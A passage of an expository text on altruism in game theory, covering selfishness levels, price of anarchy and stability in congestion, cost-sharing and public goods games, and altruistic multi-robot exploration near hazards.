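| 2 | 11 | 11.25 | 11.75 | 12 |
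| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Selfish drivers have two equilibria, both with a potential of 10. At α = ¼, the more crowded one disappears, leaving only the equilibrium with three drivers on the narrow road. At α = ¾, the only equilibrium is the even split, which minimises total travel time. The function the agents minimise still differs from total travel time, but both are lowest at the even split.

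If the selfish game has no potential, partial altruism may not create one. In matching pennies, the payoffs always sum to zero, so v_i is just (1 − α)u_i. At any α below 1, the losing agent still wants to turn its coin over, though it has less to gain. At α = 1, the agents stop switching because both are indifferent between all outcomes.

### When an equilibrium is a welfare maximum

Even if W is a potential, equilibrium only requires that no single agent can raise W by changing its own action. Several agents might still raise it by changing their actions together, so even full altruists can settle on a poor outcome.

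This can happen with smoothly varying choices too. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and both want to maximise W = 3xy − x² − y². If y is 0, then W is −x² and the best choice of x is 0. The same holds for y when x is 0, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium with W = 0. If both agents chose 1, W would be 1. The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, where W falls if either agent changes its choice alone but rises if both increase their choices by the same amount.

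Joint concavity rules out such passes. A function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. It is jointly concave if this also holds when the points differ in several agents' actions. In the example, W is not jointly concave, because it equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0 halfway between them. W is concave in each agent's action separately, so checking agents one by one is not enough.

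Suppose that W is smooth and jointly concave, and that each agent chooses from a convex set, one that contains every point between any two of its members. Suppose too that no agent's options depend on what the others choose. Every equilibrium then maximises W, for the following reasons:

1. At an equilibrium, no agent can make W start to rise by moving slightly in any direction open to it.
2. Because W is smooth, the initial effect of a joint move is the sum of the effects of the agents' separate moves. No joint move can make W start to rise either.
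3. A concave function never rises above its tangent. If W does not start to rise in some direction, it is no higher anywhere further along it.

If W is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between any two different points is above the average of its values at those points, the maximum is also unique. A weighted sum of jointly concave payoffs is itself jointly concave, so it is enough to check that each agent's payoff function is jointly concave.

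Step 2 fails if W has a sharp ridge. Suppose two agents each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and W is the smaller of the two. W is jointly concave, but if both choose 0.3, neither can raise it alone, although it would be 1 if both chose 1. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues note that agents who repeatedly choose their best response may miss the best equilibrium in non-smooth games. They propose a method where agents solve a series of simpler problems that approximate the potential from below. It converges to the best equilibrium of a slightly modified game, but needs a coordinator to pass aggregate information between the agents.

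### Traffic with a continuum of drivers

Nonatomic routing is the classical case in which altruism works in full. Since no single driver affects anyone's travel time, an altruistic driver would seem to have nothing to take into account. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, solve this by working with rates of change. They start from atomic games and let the drivers become smaller and more numerous, which gives road e an altruistic cost of

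ℓ_e(x_e) + α · x_e · ℓ_e′(x_e)

where ℓ_e′ is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The second term is the delay that extra traffic imposes on the drivers already there, per unit of extra traffic. Chen and colleagues compare this to people asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

When α = 1, the altruistic cost of a road is the derivative of its contribution to total travel time, x_eℓ_e(x_e). In equilibrium, drivers use only the routes on which this cost is lowest, so moving a little traffic between routes can't reduce the total. Moving a lot of traffic can't reduce it either if each x_eℓ_e(x_e) is convex, which is true when every road's travel time is convex and never falls as traffic increases. Fully altruistic drivers therefore minimise total travel time on any such network. As Brown (2020) observes in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic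 Congestion Games*, a planner who could design every driver's cost function could not reduce total travel time further. The argument requires a continuum of drivers because it relies on there being a halfway split between any two ways of splitting the traffic, which isn't always possible with four whole cars.

In Pigou's example, the narrow road has an altruistic cost of (1 + α)x hours when a fraction x of drivers take it. Drivers split so that this equals the 1 hour on the wide road, which gives x = 1/(1 + α). At α = ½, two-thirds of drivers take the narrow road and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 47. With full altruism (α = 1), the average reaches its minimum of 45 minutes.

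The same potential argument limits the damage when altruism is only partial. The selfish potential for a continuum of drivers, as a cost, is the area under each road's travel-time curve up to the current traffic, added over all roads. Call this area A and the total travel time C. Equally altruistic drivers minimise Ψ = (1 − α)A + αC. Since travel times never fall with traffic, A lies between 0 and C, so Ψ lies between αC and C. It follows that

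α · C(equilibrium) ≤ Ψ(equilibrium) ≤ Ψ(optimum) ≤ C(optimum)

and the price of anarchy is at most 1/α. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, first gave this bound, which holds for all networks. With α = ½, total travel time is at most twice the minimum.

Some networks come arbitrarily close to the bound, but only if travel times rise very steeply with traffic. If travel time is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio is 4/(3 + 2α − α²). The ratio is 4/3 for selfish drivers, about 1.07 at α = ½ and 1 at full altruism. Even moderate altruism removes most of the loss on such networks, as long as every driver shares it.

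### Robots exploring a hazardous area

Butler and colleagues apply the weights λ_j/λ_i to robots that explore an area containing hazards. A team may want its cheaper robots to take more of the risk, and a central planner is not always available to arrange it. Each robot plans its own route, and its payoff has three parts:

- It gains information from covering ground, especially where no robot has been.
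- It loses payoff when its planned route overlaps with the others' routes.
- It loses its value λ_i multiplied by the risk along its route. The risk is highest near known hazards, and unexplored ground adds an uncertain risk that falls as robots cover it.

One robot's route can help another, for example by making uncertain ground safer or by leaving fresh ground for others. In an earlier model, Butler and Egerstedt let an agent make only moves that satisfied a version of Hamilton's rule. In this model, each robot instead maximises its altruistic utility.

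A robot's value, λ_i, is also its welfare weight. It therefore multiplies the robot's risk once in the robot's own payoff and again in W, so W counts a unit of risk in proportion to λ_i². A robot worth 40 is about 2.7 times as valuable as one worth 15, but W counts its risk about 7.1 times as heavily. W also counts information about 2.7 times as heavily if the more valuable robot collects it, even though the team might use the map just as well either way.

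Two theorems connect equilibria to the maximum of W. The first assumes that a finite list of numbers, such as waypoint coordinates, can describe each route. It also assumes that the set of possible lists is convex and that W is smooth and strictly jointly concave in these numbers. Under these conditions, a set of routes is an equilibrium if and only if it is the unique maximum of W. This equilibrium is also Pareto optimal with respect to the robots' original payoffs, because any change that helped one robot without hurting another would raise W.

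The second theorem gives conditions under which the robots reach the equilibrium. They take turns, each calculating its best route given the others' current plans and broadcasting it. The argument for games with finitely many outcomes does not apply directly, because robots with a continuum of routes could keep making ever smaller improvements. Butler and colleagues add four assumptions: the sets of possible routes are closed and bounded as well as convex, payoffs are continuous, each robot finds its exact best response, and only one robot updates at a time. Under these assumptions, the plans converge to the maximum of W.

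If W is strictly concave in each robot's own route but not in all routes jointly, the process still provably leads to equilibria, but these might not be Pareto optimal or even locally optimal.

In the simulations, four robots explore a rectangle measuring 3 by 2 units with two known hazards. Each round, every robot plans a path of four waypoints from its current position, with waypoints at most 0.2 units apart. Butler and colleagues compare altruistic robots with selfish ones, which still avoid risk in proportion to their own value. In the illustrated run, two robots have a value of 40 and two have a value of 15. An altruistic robot of value 15 gives the payoff of a robot of value 40 a weight of about 2.67, and receives a weight of 0.375 in return. The altruistic robots spread out more than the selfish ones, whose paths overlap more, and the less valuable altruistic robots do more of the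 exploring near hazards.

The researchers then ran 50 trials in each of five configurations, which varied the robots' values and their tolerance for risk, and took four measurements:

| Measurement | Altruistic robots compared with selfish ones |
|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty about the map | About the same |
| Smallest distance between robots | Generally larger, the most consistent improvement |
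| Risk weighted by the robots' values | Lower when values were high or mixed |
| Total risk, unweighted | No improvement claimed |

Altruism thus made the robots spread out and shifted risk away from the valuable ones, but it did not produce a better map. The lower value-weighted risk is the least surprising finding, since the altruistic utilities penalise that risk heavily. Butler and colleagues also ran the planner on small wheeled robots, which explored the arena in real time and stayed a safe distance apart, helped by a separate safety filter that prevented collisions. This test showed that real robots can follow the plans, but the researchers did not use it to compare altruistic robots with selfish ones.

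The simulated task does not meet the concavity condition. Butler and colleagues note that their payoff functions are smooth but do not check whether they are concave, and the hazards alone make them non-concave. The penalty around each hazard is bell-shaped, so a robot can do equally well by passing it on the left or on the right. If the payoff were strictly concave, the route halfway between these two would be better than either, but that route runs straight through the hazard. The penalty for overlapping also prevents concavity. If two equal robots can divide two areas between them in either of two ways, the halfway plan sends both to the same place.

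A hazard breaks concavity even in a single robot's own route, so the weaker result does not apply either. The robots also find their routes by gradient ascent, which climbs from a starting guess to a nearby peak and only approximates a best response. The 50 trials differed only in those starting guesses, which would all lead to the same plan if the theorems' assumptions held.

The potential does not depend on concavity, so any route change that raises one robot's altruistic utility still raises W for the current plans. However, this guarantee covers only the next few waypoints, and none of the four measurements is W.

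## How much altruism makes the best outcome stable

At full altruism, an outcome with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium, but in many games less is enough. Apt and Schäfer write altruistic utility as u_i + aW and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest a at which at least one welfare optimum is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Since α = a/(1 + a), a level of 1 corresponds to α = ½, and an infinite level means that only full altruism works. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as a value of α and also derives one for welfare defined as a product.

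### One agent's gain and the others' loss

Suppose the agents are at a welfare optimum, and one of them could gain g by switching to another action, which would lower total welfare by L. An agent that cares about a share a of total welfare will stay if

aL ≥ g, or a ≥ g/L

Apt and Schäfer call the ratio g/L the appeal factor of the switch. It is high when the agent gains a lot and the group loses little. The optimum is an equilibrium once a is at least as large as the highest appeal factor among all agents' profitable switches. If a game has several optima, its selfishness level comes from the optimum whose highest appeal factor is lowest.

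The condition is simpler in terms of α. Since total welfare falls by L even though the agent gains g, the other agents must lose g + L between them. Converting a to α then gives

α ≥ g/(g + L) = the agent's gain / the others' loss

No amount of partial altruism can stabilise an optimum if some agent would gain by moving to another optimum, because the move doesn't lower social welfare (L = 0). Apt and Schäfer call an optimum stable if no agent can gain this way. They prove that a game with finitely many outcomes has a finite selfishness level exactly when it has a stable optimum. Every such game with a unique optimum has a stable one. So does every finite potential game, because nobody gains by moving from the optimum with the highest potential to another optimum. Matching pennies has no stable optimum, because all its outcomes are optima and the loser always gains by switching.

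In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1, the optimum is joint cooperation. An agent that defects from it gains 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3, so joint cooperation is stable once α reaches ⅔. The defection also lowers total welfare by 1, from 8 to 7, so the appeal factor is 2/1 and the selfishness level is 2, which is equivalent to α = ⅔.

Joint defection stops being stable at a much lower α. An agent that switches to cooperating against a defector loses 1 and gives the other agent 4, which is worthwhile once α exceeds ¼.

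| Altruism weight | Equilibrium without randomising | Material payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Between ¼ and ⅔ | One cooperates, the other defects | 1, 6 | 7 |
| Above ⅔ | Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 8 |

In the middle range, one agent exploits the other even though they are equally altruistic. An agent that defects instead of cooperating gains more against a cooperator than against a defector (2 rather than 1) and harms the other agent less (3 rather than 4). At the same α, one agent can therefore defect while the other cooperates. The cooperator gets 1, less than the 2 it would get if both agents were selfish.

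### Public goods and group size

In the public goods game, each of n agents decides how much of its budget to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by c and divides it equally. If c is between 1 and n, a selfish agent contributes nothing, although the total payoff is highest when everyone contributes everything.

An agent that withholds one unit keeps that unit but loses the c/n it would have got back, so it gains 1 − c/n. The group loses c − 1. The selfishness level is therefore

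(1 − c/n)/(c − 1)

With a multiplier of 1.6, this is 0.6/0.6 = 1.0 for four agents and 0.84/0.6 = 1.4 for ten. The corresponding altruism weights (α) are 0.50 and about 0.58. Raising the multiplier has a larger effect. With a multiplier of 3, four agents need an α of about 0.11.

The formula implies that the temptation to free-ride grows with group size and shrinks as the multiplier rises. Apt and Schäfer cite Ledyard's survey as evidence that experimenters had observed both patterns in the laboratory.

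Experiments support the pattern for the multiplier more consistently than the one for group size. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) combined 2,340 estimates of cooperation from six decades of experiments on Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. People cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, but the evidence on group size was inconsistent.

What experimenters hold constant may explain part of this. With a fixed multiplier c, each person's return on a contributed unit, c/n, falls as the group grows. If experimenters instead fix this return at m, the multiplier, mn, grows with the group. The threshold becomes α = (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), which falls as n rises.

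| What stays constant | α needed with 4 agents | α needed with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Return per person of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The experiments that *Dilemma of Dilemmas* reviews show the same split. Toshio Yamagishi held the multiplier constant in groups of 2 to 501 people and found that cooperation fell as groups grew, mainly among groups smaller than ten. Similarly, at a multiplier of 1.6, the α required by the formula rises from 0.25 for a pair to 0.58 for ten agents, but only to 0.62 for 501. When experimenters held the return per person constant, as Mark Isaac and James Walker did with groups of four and ten, cooperation rose with group size or stayed level.

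The statistics from Jin and colleagues fit this account loosely. Their *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* analyses 1,110 estimates from linear public goods games, controlling for the return per person. A higher return was associated with more cooperation. Larger groups also cooperated slightly more, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). In studies that directly compared groups of different sizes, larger groups cooperated less, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Jin and colleagues selected those comparisons by group size alone, regardless of what else the experimenters had held constant.

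The fit is worse for Prisoner's Dilemmas with many players. In Apt and Schäfer's version, a cooperator gives up k so that each of the other n − 1 agents gains b. The required α is therefore k/(b(n − 1)), and the selfishness level is k/(b(n − 1) − k). Both fall as the group grows, because the same sacrifice helps more people. In the version from *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, the other agents share a single benefit b. The required α is then k/b for any group size, so the measure predicts that group size has no effect on cooperation. But *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* reports that cooperation fell as these groups grew.

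People also decide differently from agents with a fixed α. In the linear public goods game, such an agent contributes everything or nothing, whatever the others do. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) describes the most common behaviour in social dilemmas as cooperating if and only if others do. The selfishness level can therefore predict which games people find harder without explaining how they choose.

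### Travellers, shared costs and roads

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of r and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. The total is highest when both claim 100, but either could then gain r − 1 by claiming 99, which would reduce the other's payoff by r + 1. Selfish agents keep undercutting until both claim 2. The selfishness level is (r − 1)/2, which is equivalent to putting a weight of α = (r − 1)/(r + 1) on the other person's payoff. A bonus of 2 therefore requires α = ⅓, while a bonus of 50 requires about 0.96.

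In a cost-sharing game, the users of each facility split its cost equally. Suppose one agent must use a facility that costs 10, and a second agent can either join it or use another that costs 1. Sharing is best for the group, with each agent paying 5 and a total cost of 10. If the second agent leaves, it saves 4 but raises the total to 11, so the selfishness level is 4, or α = 0.8. Apt and Schäfer show that when each agent chooses one facility, the level is at most max(0, r/2 − 1), where r is the ratio of the highest facility cost to the lowest, regardless of the number of agents.

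This bound fails when agents can choose bundles of facilities. Suppose that to share, the second agent also needs a facility that costs 1, and that the alternative to the whole bundle costs 1.01. Switching to the alternative saves the agent 4.99 but raises the total cost by only 0.01, so the selfishness level is 499. The selfishness level grows without limit as the increase in total cost approaches zero.

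The four-driver example is an easier case. A driver who leaves the even split for the narrow road saves 1 minute but delays two others by 1 minute each, so α = ½ is enough to keep the split stable.

| Game | Selfishness level | Same threshold as α |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (6, 4, 2, 1) | 2 | ⅔ |
| Four drivers on two roads | 1 | ½ |
| Public goods, multiplier c below n | (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) | (n − c)/(c(n − 1)) |
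| Prisoner's Dilemma with n players | k/(b(n − 1) − k) | k/(b(n − 1)) |
| Traveler's Dilemma, bonus r | (r − 1)/2 | (r − 1)/(r + 1) |
| Cournot competition, Bertrand competition, tragedy of the commons | infinite | 1 |

### Why some games need full altruism

In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent claims a fraction of a shared resource. If the claims add up to t, each unit claimed is worth 1 − t, or nothing once t reaches 1. Total welfare is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = ½. Suppose two agents each claim ¼ and one of them considers claiming slightly more.

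| Extra claim | Gain to the agent | Fall in total welfare | Appeal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 |

The appeal factor has no upper limit. Welfare is flat at its peak, so a small step of size ε lowers it by only ε², while the agent's gain is roughly proportional to ε. Whatever finite share of the lost welfare the agent counts as its own, it still benefits from a small enough step.

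The same reasoning applies to any smooth game whose optimum is in the interior, where each agent could do a little more or a little less. At such a point, a small change in one agent's action has no first-order effect on W, so the slope of its altruistic utility, (1 − α)u_i + αW, is (1 − α) times the slope of its own payoff. If its own payoff still rises in some direction, the agent will move that way at any α below 1. The public goods game doesn't have this problem because its optimum is at the edge, where everyone contributes their whole budget, and each unit withheld lowers W by a fixed amount.

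Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, has an infinite level for the same reason. Each firm gains by producing slightly more than its share of the output that maximises joint profit. Welfare here means the firms' combined profit, since their customers are not agents in the game. Fully altruistic firms would therefore behave like a cartel, and customers would pay more.

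Bertrand competition also requires an infinite level of altruism, but for a different reason. Two firms set prices, and the cheaper one makes all the sales. If both charge the price that maximises their joint profit, either can take the whole market by cutting its price by a penny. This nearly doubles its own profit and hardly changes the combined profit.

### How near partial altruism comes

An infinite selfishness level does not mean that partial altruism is useless. In the commons game, n agents with the same α claim a total of

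t = n/(n + 1 + α(n − 1))

in the equilibrium where they do not exhaust the resource. The table shows the resulting welfare as a percentage of the maximum.

| Agents | α = 0 | α = ¼ | α = ½ | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |

Because welfare is flat near its peak, agents have an incentive to move slightly away from the optimum, but these small departures reduce welfare very little. Ten agents with α = ½ therefore recover most of the welfare they would lose by being selfish, although they never reach the exact optimum.

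In Bertrand competition, by contrast, partial altruism does not change the outcome. If two firms with the same α split a profit of π, each has an altruistic utility of (1 + α)π/2. A firm that slightly undercuts the other gets a utility of almost π, which is more for any α below 1. The firms therefore undercut each other until neither makes a profit, just as selfish firms would.

Even when a finite level of altruism is enough to make the best outcome stable, a slightly lower level can end cooperation entirely. Four agents in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 contribute everything if α is slightly above ½ and nothing if it is slightly below. A small error in estimating the payoffs can therefore stop all contributions. If a designer sets α = 0.52 and the multiplier turns out to be 1.5, the required α is about 0.56 and nobody contributes.

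A designer who relies on a little altruism therefore needs to know both the selfishness level and how welfare changes below that threshold. If agents can adjust their actions smoothly and payoffs have no jumps, a moderate weight may be good enough. If choices are all-or-nothing, it is safer to aim well above the estimated threshold.

*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* shows that, across all atomic congestion games whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, the worst-case price of stability falls from about 1.58 for selfish agents to 1 at full altruism. An earlier bound by Chen and colleagues, 2/(1 + α), implies that at α = ½ the total travel time in the best equilibrium is at most a third above the optimum. Although no single level short of full altruism guarantees an exact optimum in all these games, Apt and Schäfer point out that each game has a finite selfishness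 level, so each can reach its optimum without full altruism.

### One optimal equilibrium among others

Altruism at the selfishness level ensures that some equilibrium is optimal, but other equilibria may be bad, because the level depends only on switches away from an optimum.

Suppose joint defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent 3.5 instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. The selfishness level is still 2, so joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium at α = ⅔. But an agent that switches to cooperating against a defector now loses 2.5 and gives the other 2.5, so even a fully altruistic agent has no reason to switch. Joint defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every α up to 1. The price of stability for selfish agents drops from 2 to 8/7. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level and the price of stability are unrelated in general, since a game can combine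 any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1.

They also considered a stricter measure, the smallest a at which every equilibrium is optimal, but did not find it promising because it is often infinite. In Nash's coordination game, one of their examples, the selfishness level is zero because the optimum is already an equilibrium, but the stricter measure is infinite because altruism cannot remove the bad equilibrium.

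Willis and colleagues use a different standard, under which a social dilemma is resolved only if cooperation is a dominant action for every agent. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 meets this standard as soon as α exceeds ⅔, and the linear public goods game meets it just above its threshold. A Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero because cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates. But defecting is better if the other agent defects, and in Willis and colleagues' version of the game, cooperation does not become dominant until α reaches ½.

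## Why fully altruistic agents can still settle on a poor outcome

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, an agent that switches alone reduces both payoffs from 2 to 0, so both choosing B is an equilibrium. The agents' interests are identical, so altruism doesn't change their incentives, and the price of anarchy is 5 at every altruism level α.

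The agents stay at B because each expects the other to choose B. If an agent thinks the other will choose A with probability p, then A is the better choice when 10p exceeds 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/6. In a larger group, each agent needs more confidence in the others. Suppose ten agents receive 10 each only if all of them choose A, and 2 each only if all choose B. An agent that expects each of the others to choose A independently with probability p should choose A only if p is above about 46%.

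In other games, altruism creates a coordination problem that selfish agents don't have.

### Altruists who stay where selfish agents would leave

Suppose two drivers each have a direct road that takes 1 minute per driver using it. Each can instead take a detour along the other driver's direct road and then a private lane that takes 2 minutes.

| Routes | First driver's minutes | Second driver's minutes | Total |
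|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First direct, second on detour | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First on detour, second direct | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Both on detour | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The direct road is dominant for selfish drivers. It takes 2 minutes instead of 3 if the other driver takes the detour, and 1 minute instead of 4 otherwise. Both therefore take it, which is the best outcome.

Two fully altruistic drivers can both stay on their detours even though their total travel time is three times the minimum. A driver who returns to the direct road saves 1 minute but delays the other by 1 minute, so neither has a reason to switch. If the private lanes take 1.9 minutes, altruists strictly prefer to stay, because one driver switching would raise the total from 5.8 to 5.9 minutes. A selfish driver would still switch, cutting the trip from 2.9 minutes to 2.

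Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues describe the general mechanism in *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*. When everyone is using the wrong resources, an agent that switches may add to the congestion on its new resource or leave fewer agents to share the cost of its old one. An altruist counts this harm to others as a reason to stay, so worse outcomes can become stable. For the same reason, an altruist is less inclined to abandon a good outcome.

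This intuition does not hold in every game. Altruism can also remove bad equilibria, such as joint defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the most crowded outcome for the four drivers.

The deadlock between the two drivers also depends on each car having to take a single route. Suppose both are on 2-minute detours, and the first driver could send a share ε of the trip along the direct road. The total would be 6 − 2ε + 2ε², which falls to 5.5 at ε = ½. A whole car can only choose ε = 0 or ε = 1, and both give 6. Small shifts are always possible with a continuum of drivers, which is why full altruism works there.

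*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Kenneth Corts, *Economics and Philosophy*, 2006) makes a similar case without assuming that agents reach an equilibrium. Corts requires only that each agent's action be rationalizable. An action is rationalizable if it is the best reply to some belief about what the other agents will do, provided that the belief gives them only actions they could justify in the same way.

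With 1.9-minute lanes, a selfish driver cannot justify the detour under any belief about what the other driver will do, so going direct is the only rationalizable action. An altruistic driver can justify either route, since each is the best reply if the other driver takes it too. All four outcomes are then possible, including the two where the drivers guess wrong and one spends 3.9 minutes on the road. This illustrates Corts's point that altruism can generate coordination problems where selfish agents have none. Corts also argues that agents who care about others, but less than about themselves, can lower total welfare even without a coordination problem.

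### The worst case in four kinds of game

*The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) shows that the price of anarchy can rise with altruism. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to other games. In the table, all agents have the same α, and each figure is the highest price of anarchy possible for that kind of game.

| Kind of game | Formula | α = 0 | α = ¼ | α = ½ | α = ¾ | α = 1 |
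|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, costs linear in traffic | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.8 | 2.91 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, ten agents | n/(1 − α) | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 | no limit |
| Utility games with diminishing returns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each, same options for all | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1 |

The two-driver example reaches the limit of 3 for linear congestion games with full altruists. For partial altruists, Chen and colleagues give a three-agent game that reaches the corresponding limit for any α. Each agent has a main resource, which costs each user (1 + α) times the number of users, and a minor resource, which costs each user the number of users. An agent can use either its own two resources or the other two agents' main resources and one of their minor ones.

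At α = ½, each agent's cost is 2.5 if all agents use their own resources and 7 if none do. If one agent returns to its own resources while the others do not, it lowers its own cost by 0.5 but raises the others' total cost by 1. It gives that increase a weight of ½, which cancels its saving, so it has no reason to return. The price of anarchy is 7/2.5 = 2.8.

In cost-sharing games, the damage has no upper limit. Suppose n agents can all use a facility that costs 1, but are all using one that costs n/(1 − α). With ten agents and α = ½, the bad facility costs 20 and each agent pays 2. An agent that switches to the good facility pays 1, saving 1, but the other nine must then pay 2 more in total. The agent gives that extra cost half weight, which cancels its saving, so it stays. A full altruist would stay however expensive the bad facility was, because if only one agent leaves, the group pays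 for both facilities.

In a utility game, agents choose things to build or cover, and welfare depends only on the combined set they choose. Returns diminish, so adding an item to a larger set raises welfare by no more than adding it to a smaller one. The model also assumes that each agent receives at least what it adds to welfare and that payoffs sum to no more than total welfare.

Chen and colleagues show that altruism neither raises nor lowers the worst case in these games, even if agents differ in how altruistic they are. In their example, one agent must cover either site 1 or site 2, while the other can cover site 1 or do nothing. Welfare is the number of sites covered. If the first agent covers site 1 and the other does nothing, welfare is 1, and neither agent can raise it by switching alone. Welfare would be 2 if the first agent covered site 2 and the other covered site 1.

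Altruism does help when each agent picks a single resource and all have the same options, as the four drivers did. If the agents are fully altruistic, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises is then optimal. This can fail when their options differ. Suppose that Ann must use road X, Ben can use X or Y, and Cara can use Y or Z. Roads X and Y each take 1 minute per driver on the road, and Z takes 2.

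With Ann and Ben on X and Cara on Y, the total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. If Ben alone moved to Y, the total would stay at 5, and if Cara alone moved to Z, it would rise to 6, but if both moved, it would fall to 4. Ben could get the same result alone if he could move straight to Z. When everyone has the same options, an agent can always move directly from an overused resource to an underused one, so agents never need a chain of moves like this to improve the total. Without equal options, the worst case again rises from 2.5 to 3, even though each agent still uses only one resource.

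Randomising also undoes the benefit of altruism. Suppose ten drivers each pick one of ten identical roads at random, and a road takes 1 minute for each driver on it. Their expected total travel time is 19 minutes, compared with 10 if each takes a different road. No driver can reduce the expected total by changing only their own choice, because every road has the same expected number of other drivers. Chen and colleagues show that this remains an equilibrium at every level of altruism, and that the ratio of the expected total to the best possible total approaches 2 as the number of drivers and roads grows.

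Caring about some agents but not others can be worse than either selfishness or full altruism. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* proves that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games can reach 17/3, or about 5.67, if each pair of agents has its own weight between 0 and 1 for how much one cares about the other. This can happen even when all friendships are mutual and agents give full weight to friends and none to strangers. If an agent may care more about another than about itself, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

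### How the bounds work

Most of these bounds come from a method called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden developed for selfish agents and Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. It compares an equilibrium with the optimum by asking what would happen if each agent, acting alone, switched to its part of the optimum. In equilibrium, no agent gains from this switch, so for each agent i:

i's cost now ≤ i's cost after switching + α · (the resulting rise in others' costs)

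Adding these inequalities over all agents puts the total equilibrium cost, C(equilibrium), on the left. A class of games is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that the sum on the right is never more than λ · C(optimum) + μ · C(equilibrium). The definition requires this for any two outcomes, whether or not they are an equilibrium and an optimum. It follows that

C(equilibrium) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(optimum)

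The remaining work is to find suitable values of λ and μ. For cost sharing, λ = n and μ = α, which gives a bound of n/(1 − α). For linear congestion games, λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3, which gives (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). The method cannot produce the better bound of 4/(3 + α) for agents that each pick one resource from the same list, because a smoothness bound also covers agents that randomise.

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) identifies games whose smoothness bound is the same at every level of altruism. In these games, an agent's own cost is the cost its presence adds for society. When an agent switches actions, its own cost and the total cost change by the same amount, so a selfish agent already behaves like a full altruist. Rahn and Schäfer use these games to bound the loss in other games, including scheduling games and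 auctions.

### The best equilibrium improves while the worst deteriorates

Altruism improves the best equilibrium in the same games where it can make the worst one worse. For linear congestion games, *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* gives the exact worst-case price of stability, which in terms of α is

(1 + √3)/(α + √3)

For cost sharing, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound of (1 − α)H_n + α, where H_n = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. With ten agents, H_n is about 2.93.

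| Price of stability | α = 0 | α = ¼ | α = ½ | α = ¾ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst case | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, ten agents, upper bound | 2.93 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1 |

As α goes from 0 to 1 in linear congestion games, the price of stability falls by 0.58 and the price of anarchy rises by 0.5. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* says the slightly larger fall always compensates for the rise. But agents reach only one equilibrium, so improving the best one doesn't help agents who are stuck in the worst.

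The price of stability matters more when something, such as a network protocol, guides the agents. A navigation app could recommend the best set of routes, and full altruists who expected each other to follow the advice would have no reason to deviate from it. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, a single message, "choose A", is enough.

Agents that learn by themselves have no such guarantee. Suppose the two agents in that game start with random actions, then take turns in random order choosing their best reply. If their starting actions differ, whichever agent moves first copies the other. They end up at A half the time and B half the time, so each receives 6 on average.

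The smoothness bounds also cover agents that never settle on an equilibrium. A learner has no regret if, over a long period, no fixed action would have given it a better average result. Chen and colleagues prove that when all agents have no regret, the average total cost stays within the smoothness bound, which is 3 for full altruists in linear congestion games. Two altruistic drivers who took their 2-minute detours every day would have no regret, because neither could have lowered the total by always going direct while the other still took a detour.

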